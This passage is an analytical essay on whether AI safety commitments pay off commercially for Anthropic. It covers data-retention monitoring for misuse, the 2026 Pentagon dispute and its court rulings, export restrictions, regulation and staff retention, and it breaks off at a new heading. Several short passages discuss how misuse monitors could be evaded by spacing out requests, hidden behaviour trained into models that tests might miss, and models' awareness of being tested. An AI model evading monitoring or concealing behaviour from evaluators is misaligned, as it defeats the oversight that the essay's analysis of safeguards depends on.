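In an August risk report, Anthropic predicted that its data retention rule for Fable would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Zvi notes that Anthropic discussed Fable's data retention again in its October prospectus.

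The words in brackets describe the usual problem for a company that is more careful than its rivals. If every developer had kept data for 30 days, customers could not have avoided it by switching. The law produces this result in one narrow area. OpenAI has to report apparent images of child sexual abuse, so it keeps flagged images for manual review even for customers with zero retention. Because other developers have the same duty, a customer gains nothing by leaving OpenAI to avoid it. No law required developers to keep data for 30 days to detect cyberattacks, so Anthropic's rivals were free to offer better terms.

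OpenAI did so on 19 August. It already offered zero retention, though some accounts describe this as the introduction. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) committed the company to keeping the arrangement for its most advanced models and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. It also said that "some recent frontier-model deployments" had required customers to let a provider keep sensitive content, and that this conflicted with many organizations' obligations. It didn't name Anthropic, but the description fits Anthropic's rule.

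OpenAI's head of product policy described a pattern that checking one request at a time could miss, in which someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Private Safety Processing would look for such patterns automatically, using data stored either on the customer's own systems or on OpenAI's systems under encryption keys the customer holds. OpenAI would learn only the type and severity of a suspected problem. The customer could investigate the alert and would decide whether to share the conversation, for example to appeal a suspension.

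OpenAI's new system would increase its monitoring of customers with zero retention, because the company's existing checks on them looked at each interaction separately. So this was not a simple case of a rival winning customers by doing less for safety. But in August OpenAI was still testing a preview of the system with early customers, and a customer choosing a supplier that month could be sure only of the privacy, not the extra monitoring.

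Customers' complaints seem to have started Anthropic's redesign, though OpenAI's offer may have sped it up or made it more generous. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would let businesses keep the data on their own cloud systems. Anthropic had already been working on this option for months with customers in highly regulated industries, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns*.

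This is clearer evidence of market pressure than the spread of safety frameworks after 2023. Anthropic said it feared losing business, and within three months it changed its terms in favour of privacy.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September. Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that more than 100 customers helped design it, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators class as globally important. Eight members of a group that represents the security chiefs of large banks worked out that a bank would need to know who holds the data and the keys, what automated review can see, and when a person may look. Help Net Security cautions that these were large buyers who chose to take part, so their views may not represent the wider market.

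In an EFS deployment, a customer can store its prompts and Claude's answers in its own cloud account and encrypt them with its own keys, but it must keep them for 30 days. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic's software, which the cloud provider runs, periodically scans the stored data for signs of a sophisticated attack. If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. The case contains no prompts or answers, and the team can feed it into its existing network monitoring software, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot open the related data.

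| Arrangement | Where the data is | Can automated systems connect separate requests? | Who can read a flagged conversation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary zero retention | Nowhere, once the model has answered | No | Nobody at the provider |
| Anthropic's rule of June 2026 | With Anthropic or a cloud company that resells Claude | Yes | A few approved reviewers |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | On the customer's systems, or on OpenAI's under the customer's keys | Yes | The customer, who may share it |
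| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud account, under its own keys | Yes | The customer |

Stripe's security chief had praised the June rule, and Stripe was also among the companies that endorsed its replacement. Stripe said EFS would let it use the new models while keeping conversation logs in its own cloud account. A company can sincerely support both designs, but Stripe's support for the June rule was poor evidence that customers in general would accept that rule.

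Analysts treated the change as a selling point. Anthropic presented Fable 5.1, which it released at the same time, as an advance in coding and office work, but Constellation Research, in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*, saw data terms and price as the big win for customers. Because data terms and price changed together, later sales of Fable 5.1 cannot show what privacy alone was worth. The price of EFS cannot show this either, because Anthropic provides it free. Customers pay their cloud provider for storage, which Anthropic expects to be an "immaterial" cost next to their other cloud fees.

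### What Anthropic gave up in the meantime

Anthropic announced EFS before it was ready. In the meantime, it let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention. Automated filters still checked each request as it arrived, but nobody stored the data needed to connect one request with another. In August Anthropic had called its 30-day retention rule essential for detecting attacks that can be seen only by connecting requests. Within weeks it waived the rule for some of the customers who had objected to it, almost three months before they received an early version of EFS.

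The risk may have been modest, because Anthropic chose which organizations were eligible, a large bank is an unlikely place to find someone planning mass murder, and Anthropic kept the right to withdraw the arrangement if anyone misused it. But one of its own reasons for retaining data was that business customers' credentials could be stolen, and a thief using a bank's credentials would get the same privacy as the bank. Anthropic had evidently decided that losing these customers, or keeping them on older models, was worse than a temporary gap in its monitoring. A commercial company could reasonably make that choice, but it shows that customers' wishes can outweigh a safety measure they don't value.

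The early version of EFS arrived on 23 November, four days after Anthropic's shares began trading. It worked on Anthropic's platform and through Amazon and Google, with Microsoft support to follow. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30 days' retention as the default for every Fable and Mythos model, although some reports said the company had dropped the requirement. Only eligible organizations can get exceptions, and the temporary zero-retention option mainly covers their internal applications. A small company that did not qualify and had no compliance department to argue its case still had to accept the original terms to use Fable.

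The companies are still competing over privacy. OpenAI is testing a method called private inference, which would hide prompts and answers from the company even while its models process them. That would go further than either company's current system. It is the kind of improvement that a race to the top should produce, in this case over something customers want for themselves.

### Where the new design is weaker

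EFS works best when the customer is the victim. A bank wants to know if a thief is using its credentials or if one of its own AI agents is breaking into a database. Its security staff know which activity is normal, so they may investigate an alert better than an outsider could. Anthropic's September threat report described an attack on roughly 50 organizations in which an AI agent gave tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. A company whose account was used in such an attack would have strong reason to act on a warning.

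Sending detailed alerts to the customer works less well when the customer is the source of the danger. If the people misusing Claude control the company's account, they receive the alert. Anthropic learns that something is wrong but cannot read the conversations to find out what, so it may have to decide whether to suspend the customer without knowing whether the customer is at fault. The original rule, which let Anthropic's own reviewers read the conversations, was better suited to such cases. A company may also be slow to investigate a problem that would embarrass it, or may lack the staff to examine every alert.

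Outsiders also cannot judge how much detection EFS preserves. Anthropic says that finding patterns requires storing data "for a meaningful period of time", but it does not explain why this should be 30 days. Help Net Security points out that the company also has not said how long a period its software examines at once. If the software looked at only a few days at a time, an attacker could avoid detection by spacing out the requests. Anthropic may be keeping the figure secret for that reason, but customers then have to trust that the new system catches what the old one would have caught.

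Better detection of misuse also costs Anthropic money, because it loses a paying customer each time it catches one breaking its rules, and the people this protects are mostly not its customers. The company estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $2 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. It continues to earn money from such customers while it investigates them, and it expects their share of revenue to fall as its enforcement improves. Some of them may have broken only commercial terms, so the estimate does not measure dangerous use.

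## Governments as buyers, regulators and opponents

A government can reward a trustworthy developer by buying its models, by passing rules that the developer already meets, or by giving it access to officials and some influence over policy. British officials gave Anthropic such influence in 2023, when they asked every large developer for a policy much like the one Anthropic had just published. But a government that dislikes a developer's terms can also order other customers to stop using its models, while a bank in the same position can only take its own business elsewhere.

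Developers use the word "safety" for two things that government buyers value differently. Technical safety concerns how a model behaves, such as whether it follows instructions, makes things up or resists attackers, and it makes the product better for the buyer. A limit on use is a contract term that forbids the customer from using the model for certain purposes, however well it works, so it makes the product less useful. In the buyer-choice model, a buyer who resents such limits gives them a negative weight, and the developer has to make up for each one with more capability or a lower price.

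Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was mainly about limits on use.

### A contract with two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The fullest account of what followed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the undisputed facts of a lawsuit Anthropic later brought. A Pentagon security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret work. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

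The clearance rewarded good security, which is a form of product safety. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that three other American AI companies got contracts with the same maximum value, so the agreement is weaker evidence about Anthropic's reputation.

Anthropic supplied the Pentagon with Claude Gov, a version of its model with looser rules than the commercial one. The Pentagon could use it for tasks such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons that operate without human control. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing these two limits, so it relied on the Pentagon to keep to the contract.

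In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two limits. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so no developer could sell to the Pentagon on Anthropic's terms.

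Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to control weapons by itself, which is an argument about technical safety. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to deal with. A better model would weaken the argument about weapons but strengthen the one about surveillance, because it could monitor more people.

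### The ultimatum and the ban

On 24 February 2026, in the same week that Anthropic loosened its safety policy, Hegseth met Dario Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, because one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

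Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept the terms. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

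Agencies began to comply the same day. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and the General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's purchasing, suspended it on a platform that other agencies used. Within a week, the Treasury, the State Department and several others had also stopped using it or begun phasing it out.

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. His under secretary Emil Michael had written the memo justifying the designation. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating, writing "we are very close here".

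The Pentagon had little trouble finding other suppliers. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the ban. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems. xAI received an F in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, so a low rating from outside safety experts evidently did not disqualify a company from classified work.

### The government's case and Anthropic's answer

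The best argument for the government's position is that elected officials, not private companies, should control the military. Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official quoted by Zvi in *Anthropic and the DoW*, wrote that "No private company can dictate normative terms of use" for the most sensitive national security systems. Voters can remove a president who misuses such systems, but not Anthropic's chief executive. Terms of use are also open to interpretation, and a commander may not have time to argue about what a phrase like "mass surveillance" covers.

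Officials cited three incidents as evidence that the problem was practical. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In December, according to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. An Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

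Anthropic had answers to the first and third of these. The disease agency had been using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon, before the ban, that Anthropic did not object to the military's use of Claude in the operation. The proposed phone call is better evidence for the government, since a supplier that grants exceptions case by case has a say in operations. But the call would have been necessary only for the two uses that the contract ruled out.

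Michael's memo also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. The government stopped relying on this claim after Anthropic presented evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government argued instead that Anthropic might secretly train limits into a future model and that the Pentagon's tests might miss them, as Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* reports.

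This second fear is harder to dismiss. Anthropic tells investors that its models' awareness of tests limits how well it can assess them. If Anthropic cannot be sure of finding hidden behaviour in its own model, neither can the Pentagon. But every developer's models have this problem, and the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI.

That left trust as the only objection specific to Anthropic. The government said it could not trust the company to protect the integrity of its models because Anthropic had been hostile in the press. Anthropic's willingness to refuse a powerful customer, which helped earn its admirers' trust, gave the government a reason to distrust it.

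None of this explains why the government went further than cancelling the contract. Dean Ball, a policy analyst also quoted by Zvi, thought Lewin's principle was entirely defensible but said the government should enforce it by ending business with companies that reject it. Amodei had offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and on 9 March the company challenged each designation in a separate court.

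| | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who the risk must come from | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes, according to the court | No, according to the majority |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |
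| Effect | Ends this designation and Hegseth's ban on dealings with Anthropic | The Pentagon can exclude Anthropic's products from its systems and from contractors' work for it |

In California, Lin had suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them in August. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them publicly, which violated its right to free speech, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government's whole justification was Michael's four-page memo, written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Lin also held that the law did not allow Hegseth to stop defence contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

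The appeals court in Washington deferred more to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

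The D.C. Circuit's September ruling depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The law covers the risk that someone will manipulate a product in a way that disrupts how it works. Anthropic argued that Congress meant things like sabotage and malicious code. But Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, even if it does so with "noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to worry that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law also requires malice. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation a "spectacular overreach".

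The majority's reasoning could affect developers that have never argued with the Pentagon. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is a basic safety technique, and Anthropic's 2023 policy listed it as a safeguard even for its second-lowest risk level. If such training counts as manipulation, officials could use that reasoning against any developer whose models' refusals they find inconvenient. Seventeen former national security officials similarly argued to the court in October that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

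On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the full court has overturned rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

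Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that, until the courts rule otherwise, federal contractors that rely on Claude risk breaching their contracts. The law firm points out that the government needed to win only one of the two cases to create this risk.

### What the refusal cost

The contract was a small part of Anthropic's business. It was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.7% of Anthropic's annualized revenue of $14 billion in February 2026. By May, annualized revenue had passed $47 billion, and the contract's share would have been about 0.2%.

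Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract terms only after it had grown large enough to do without the money. In 2023, when its revenue was about $100 million, the same contract could have doubled it. A smaller developer would have found it much harder to refuse, so the episode is poor evidence that a struggling challenger could do the same.

Hegseth's ban on dealings with Anthropic threatened far more revenue than the contract was worth. In its lawsuit, Anthropic said the full set of restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, including between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients. More than 100 business customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

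These figures describe what Anthropic feared before Lin blocked the broadest restrictions, when it needed to show serious harm to persuade her to act. Anthropic still puts its lost business in the billions of dollars, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian summary of reports by Al Jazeera and Reuters, but no court has confirmed that estimate. Anthropic was more cautious in its prospectus, where it told investors that it "may experience material revenue losses", according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also warned of damage to its standing with commercial customers, partners and staff.

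Anthropic's total sales show no sign of such losses, but they grew fast enough to hide a large one. Its annual sales rate more than tripled between February and May, to $47 billion. If the dispute had cost it $2 billion a year in sales by then, the rate would otherwise have been $49 billion, and an outsider could not have noticed the difference. Ramp's figures show Anthropic passing OpenAI in business customers in April, but they may include few of the defence contractors with most reason to leave.

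### What the refusal gained

On 28 February, the day after Trump's order, Claude topped Apple's US chart of free apps. Harris and Cho also mention reports that people uninstalled ChatGPT to protest OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. This is the clearest case so far of the public rewarding Anthropic for a stand on principle.

However, a chart position is weak evidence of lasting commercial gain. It reflects an app's downloads relative to other apps, and many people who download a free app never pay for it or soon stop using it. At $20 a month, Anthropic would need about 417,000 new subscribers who stayed for a year to replace the $100 million from the contract, and more than eight million to replace $2 billion in lost business. Consumers are also a minor part of Anthropic's market, since businesses supply about 80% of its revenue.

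The new users' motives are uncertain too. Some probably admired Anthropic's limits on surveillance and weapons, but others may have wanted to annoy the president or been curious about a company newly in the news. Even the admirers were responding to limits on how the model could be used, so their downloads are weak evidence of whether they would accept a less capable model because its developer tested it more carefully.

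Anthropic also regained some access to the government within weeks, though its reputation for safety was probably not the main reason. In April it announced Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Because of the danger, it gave the model to only about 50 partners, and it briefed senior officials before any outsider could use it. On 17 April, six weeks after the government had called Anthropic a threat to national security, Amodei discussed working together with senior White House officials. The press reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use Mythos.

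A careful release may have made those conversations easier. But officials wanted Mythos for its capabilities, and they would have had much less reason to overlook the dispute if Anthropic's model had been second-rate. A trailing developer that offended the government would not have a leading model to help repair the relationship.

### The export restrictions of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals' access to both models, including that of Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled the models for every customer. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic then restored both models.

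This dispute was about technical safety. Anthropic said the letter gave no details, but it understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable's safeguards. Thompson (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* that Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models, appears to have reported the method. Anthropic said the demonstration it had reviewed had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a workaround.

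If Anthropic described the method accurately, few models could meet the standard the government applied. Harris and Cho cite a December 2025 report in which Britain's AI Security Institute found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it had tested. But officials may have known more than they told Anthropic, and the company had a strong commercial interest in downplaying the problem.

Anthropic's warnings may have made the restrictions more likely. Two months earlier it had said that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release to the public. An official who believed that warning would be alarmed to hear that someone had bypassed the safeguards on Fable, which used the same technology. A developer that says less about the dangers of its models gives officials less reason to act. The earlier quarrel with the Pentagon could also explain why the government moved so quickly, and there is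 no good way to separate the two explanations.

Businesses that had built Fable into their products lost access without notice, and the prospectus warns that the government could do something similar again. For these customers, reliability includes whether the model stays available, and they will have seen that Anthropic's relations with Washington made it a riskier supplier than its rivals on that measure.

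### Rules that a careful developer already meets

A new law can help a careful developer by making its rivals pay for something it already does. Suppose a law requires every large developer to have a formal process for managing catastrophic risk. Complying might cost $2 million for a company that already has such a process and $20 million for one that has to build it. The careful company's $18 million advantage is less than 0.2% of revenue for a rival that earns $10 billion a year, so it would hardly affect the rival's prices, let alone its customers' choice of supplier.

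Actual laws probably give Anthropic even less of an advantage over its main competitors. California requires leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and New York will do so from January 2027. The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, but not to publish a framework. Anthropic published its framework in 2023, but its main competitors had all published theirs by February 2025. These laws are a greater burden for companies with weaker processes and for newcomers that grow large enough to be covered.

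Careless developers have much more reason to comply with safety laws, and so to bear the same costs as careful ones, when the fines are large. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), which Anthropic endorsed before it passed, limits fines to $1 million per violation. A company that saved $10 million by ignoring one of its requirements would still be $9 million ahead after paying the maximum fine for one violation. The European Union's AI Act (2024) allows fines of up to 3% of a model developer's worldwide annual turnover. For a company with Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion, that would be up to $138 million.

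The outside audits that Illinois will require from 2028 would also favour a developer that already keeps good records of its tests and incidents.

Regulation may help a careful developer more by stopping rivals from undercutting it than by giving it an advantage. If a law had required every developer to keep customers' data for 30 days, Anthropic could have kept its safeguard without losing business, though it would have gained no advantage over OpenAI.

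A developer that gains influence in Sacramento or Brussels by asking for such rules may lose some in Washington. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to shape regulation for its own benefit. Amodei told his staff in February 2026 that the Pentagon disliked the company partly because it supported AI regulation and had not supported Trump. Lin's findings concern Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon and do not settle whether Amodei was right about these other reasons.

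### Safety as a source of power

Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, argues more broadly that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its commercial interests aggressively and even to challenge the American government. Writing on 15 June, while Fable was still offline, he asked why a company that considered Mythos so dangerous had released Fable at all, and why it was now resisting a government that had done what the company claimed to want.

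Thompson notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have together lost tens of billions of dollars building advanced models that cheaper, open competitors then imitate. He finds Anthropic's behaviour understandable because a company in that position has to keep releasing better products. But he thinks the way Anthropic justifies that behaviour is unusual. A company convinced that the world is safer when it leads can treat almost anything that helps it stay ahead as a contribution to safety.

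Anthropic's statements and conduct that year partly rebut Hegseth's accusation that it sought control over military operations. Amodei wrote in February that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, not private companies, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The company offered to help its customer leave. It contested the June order in public but obeyed it the same day, even though doing so hurt the company considerably.

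The reply is weaker against Thompson's point about self-justification, which does not depend on Anthropic being insincere. A better test is what the company does when safety and profit conflict. Anthropic put billions of dollars at risk by refusing the Pentagon, when it could have accepted the same terms as its competitors. But it waived its data-retention rule for some customers once the rule threatened sales, and in June it argued that Fable's flaws were minor, which would also help get the product back on sale. Its record supports neither the view that safety always comes first nor the view that it is only a pretext.

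Anthropic's opponents have also used its warnings against it. In November the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, asked the appeals court not to rehear the Pentagon case and cited the company's own statements about the threats that advanced AI poses to the world (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). The institute had criticized Lin's decision in August, arguing in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that the military faces too much uncertainty when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of technology its missions depend on.

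## Recruiting and keeping staff

Some AI researchers believe that advanced AI could kill a great many people, and they don't want to help build it carelessly. They may accept lower pay to join or stay with a careful developer. Customers, by contrast, have little selfish reason to pay for preventing catastrophes, and a government may punish a developer for the limits that come with such precautions.

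Where researchers choose to work also affects capability, because few people know how to train the most advanced models. If the leader and the challenger each employ 100 of these people and ten move from the leader to the challenger, the challenger will have 110 and the leader 90. In the race model, safety only slows a team down. But if caution attracts scarce researchers, a challenger regains some of the speed it loses by being careful, and may narrow the gap even if no customer cares about safety.

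### Lower pay for preferred work

Biologists make a similar trade, accepting lower pay for the freedom to publish. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) studied postdoctoral biologists, many of whom had several job offers, and compared the offers each person received. Some employers let their scientists publish research and others did not. In the working-paper version of the study, firms that allowed publishing paid 25% less on average.

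The result depends on comparing offers to the same person. A strong biologist might be offered $120,000 by a firm that forbids publishing and $90,000 by one that allows it, while a weaker biologist might be offered $80,000 and $60,000. Each would give up 25% to publish. But someone who saw only the strong biologist's $90,000 and the weaker one's $80,000 would conclude that firms pay extra to scientists who publish.

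A challenger that could pay researchers 25% less could hire four for every three that a rival hired with the same payroll. But AI researchers may give up less pay to work at a safer company than biologists did to be allowed to publish. Publications help a scientist get the next job, whereas a developer's caution mostly benefits other people. Applicants can also ask whether a firm lets its staff publish, but they can see little of an AI company's safety work. Employees learn much more after they join, so their decision to stay is better evidence of a company's safety than their decision to join, provided they aren't staying for the money.

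### Movement between the companies

Much of the press coverage of AI recruitment relies on SignalFire (2025), a report by a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and helps them hire. It found that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there at the end of their second year, the highest share among the companies it compared. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour.

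*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports newer figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies.

| Company | Staff still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki) | Share of recent DeepMind leavers who went there (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 25% |
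| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | – |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 14% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) | 21% |

SignalFire used LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and may not keep up to date. Anthropic's retention lead over DeepMind is also tiny. If SignalFire's figure for Anthropic covers 200 people, that lead amounts to four people.

The ratios of moves are more striking, but they may partly reflect the companies' sizes. If a rival had four times as many engineers as Anthropic, and engineers at both were equally likely to switch, four would join Anthropic for each one who left for the rival. With that difference in size, a ratio of 8 to 1 would mean that the rival's engineers were only twice as likely to switch, if SignalFire simply counted moves. SignalFire expected some of the movement from DeepMind, which had a larger and longer-serving team.

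Fast growth also inflates Zeki's ratio of hires to departures. Since 2022, research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI. If both companies grew at those rates in 2025, the ratios imply that Anthropic lost about 7 people for every 100 it had at the start of the year, and OpenAI about 21. Anthropic's advantage in keeping staff is therefore smaller than the ratios make it look, but still large.

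Neither data set records why people moved. Among those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, almost as many went to Meta as to Anthropic, although Meta scored lower than DeepMind on the Future of Life Institute's safety index (D+ against C). Many of those who left were evidently not looking for a more careful employer.

### Departures over safety

Some people have left OpenAI over safety concerns, starting with Anthropic's founders. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), former employees say the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such powerful technology. Personal conflicts also contributed. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* describes slights and power struggles, especially between Dario Amodei and OpenAI's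 Greg Brockman.

Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic in mid-2024. He had led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Goldman (2026) quotes his complaint that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Anthropic, the challenger, gained a senior researcher who had publicly criticized the leader's approach to safety, as the argument for selling trust predicts. But such cases probably get disproportionate attention, because people who leave over safety are more likely to say why than people who leave for money.

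In the summer of 2025, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg personally made very large job offers to researchers at several companies, including Anthropic. According to OODA Loop, Amodei refused to match the offers because that would have been unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached. He said that employees were staying anyway. He had an obvious interest in saying so, since people who think their colleagues are leaving may look for other jobs themselves.

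TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* puts Amodei's refusal alongside SignalFire's retention figures. But those figures cover people who joined between 2021 and early 2023, and SignalFire published them before Meta's summer campaign, so they cannot show how staff responded to it. Zeki's ratio for 2025, the year of the campaign, suggests that Anthropic did not lose staff in large numbers.

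### Shares, products and research freedom

Employees who turned Meta down may not have given up any money. Anthropic's outstanding stock options let staff buy shares at an average of $2.89 each, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. In April 2026, some current and former employees sold shares back to the company for $25.91 each, about nine times as much. Nobody could have been sure of that gain in 2025, but Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled between March and July that year, so staying was a reasonable financial bet.

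Share awards also discourage people from leaving. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic's options were worth $98.2 billion more than they would cost to exercise. About $48 billion of that came from options that staff could not yet exercise, which employees usually lose if they quit. An employee who had lost faith in the company's safety work would still have had a strong reason to stay another year.

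Current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that colleagues had left because of rivals' cash offers, low morale, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Nolan does not list safety among the reasons. SignalFire also leaves safety out of its explanation of Anthropic's success. It credits Anthropic's open debate, flexible working and the freedom it gives researchers, and adds that engineers like to work for companies whose products they use.

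AI researchers who value research freedom are the closest parallel to Stern's biologists. In 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its review of research papers and delayed some by six months to keep useful ideas from competitors. Zeki thinks this weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. If so, DeepMind lost part of the wage discount that Stern measured, but because of limits on publishing rather than concerns about safety. Companies can also keep engineers without offering research freedom or a reputation for safety. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) ranks Google, Netflix, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon as the leaders in keeping top engineers.

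The mission better explains how Anthropic recruited in its first years, when it had no popular product and nobody knew what its shares would be worth. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls a recruiter asking whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, as all the founders had done. The question would have put off applicants who mainly wanted to get rich, so it helped Anthropic select people who cared about something else.

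Vendrov, recalling these conversations from memory, says he decided to join Anthropic when a founder told him that serious people in Washington were watching AI closely and trusted the founder. Anthropic's influence attracted Vendrov more than its caution did. A company needs strong models to keep that influence, so recruits like him may support faster development than recruits who mainly fear the technology.

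In Anthropic's prospectus, the founders call their devotion to the mission a competitive advantage that attracts talented people, according to newmoney's Greek summary, *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. They also point out that all seven of them are still at the company, which is unusual in the industry; most of OpenAI's founders, for example, have left.

### When staff object

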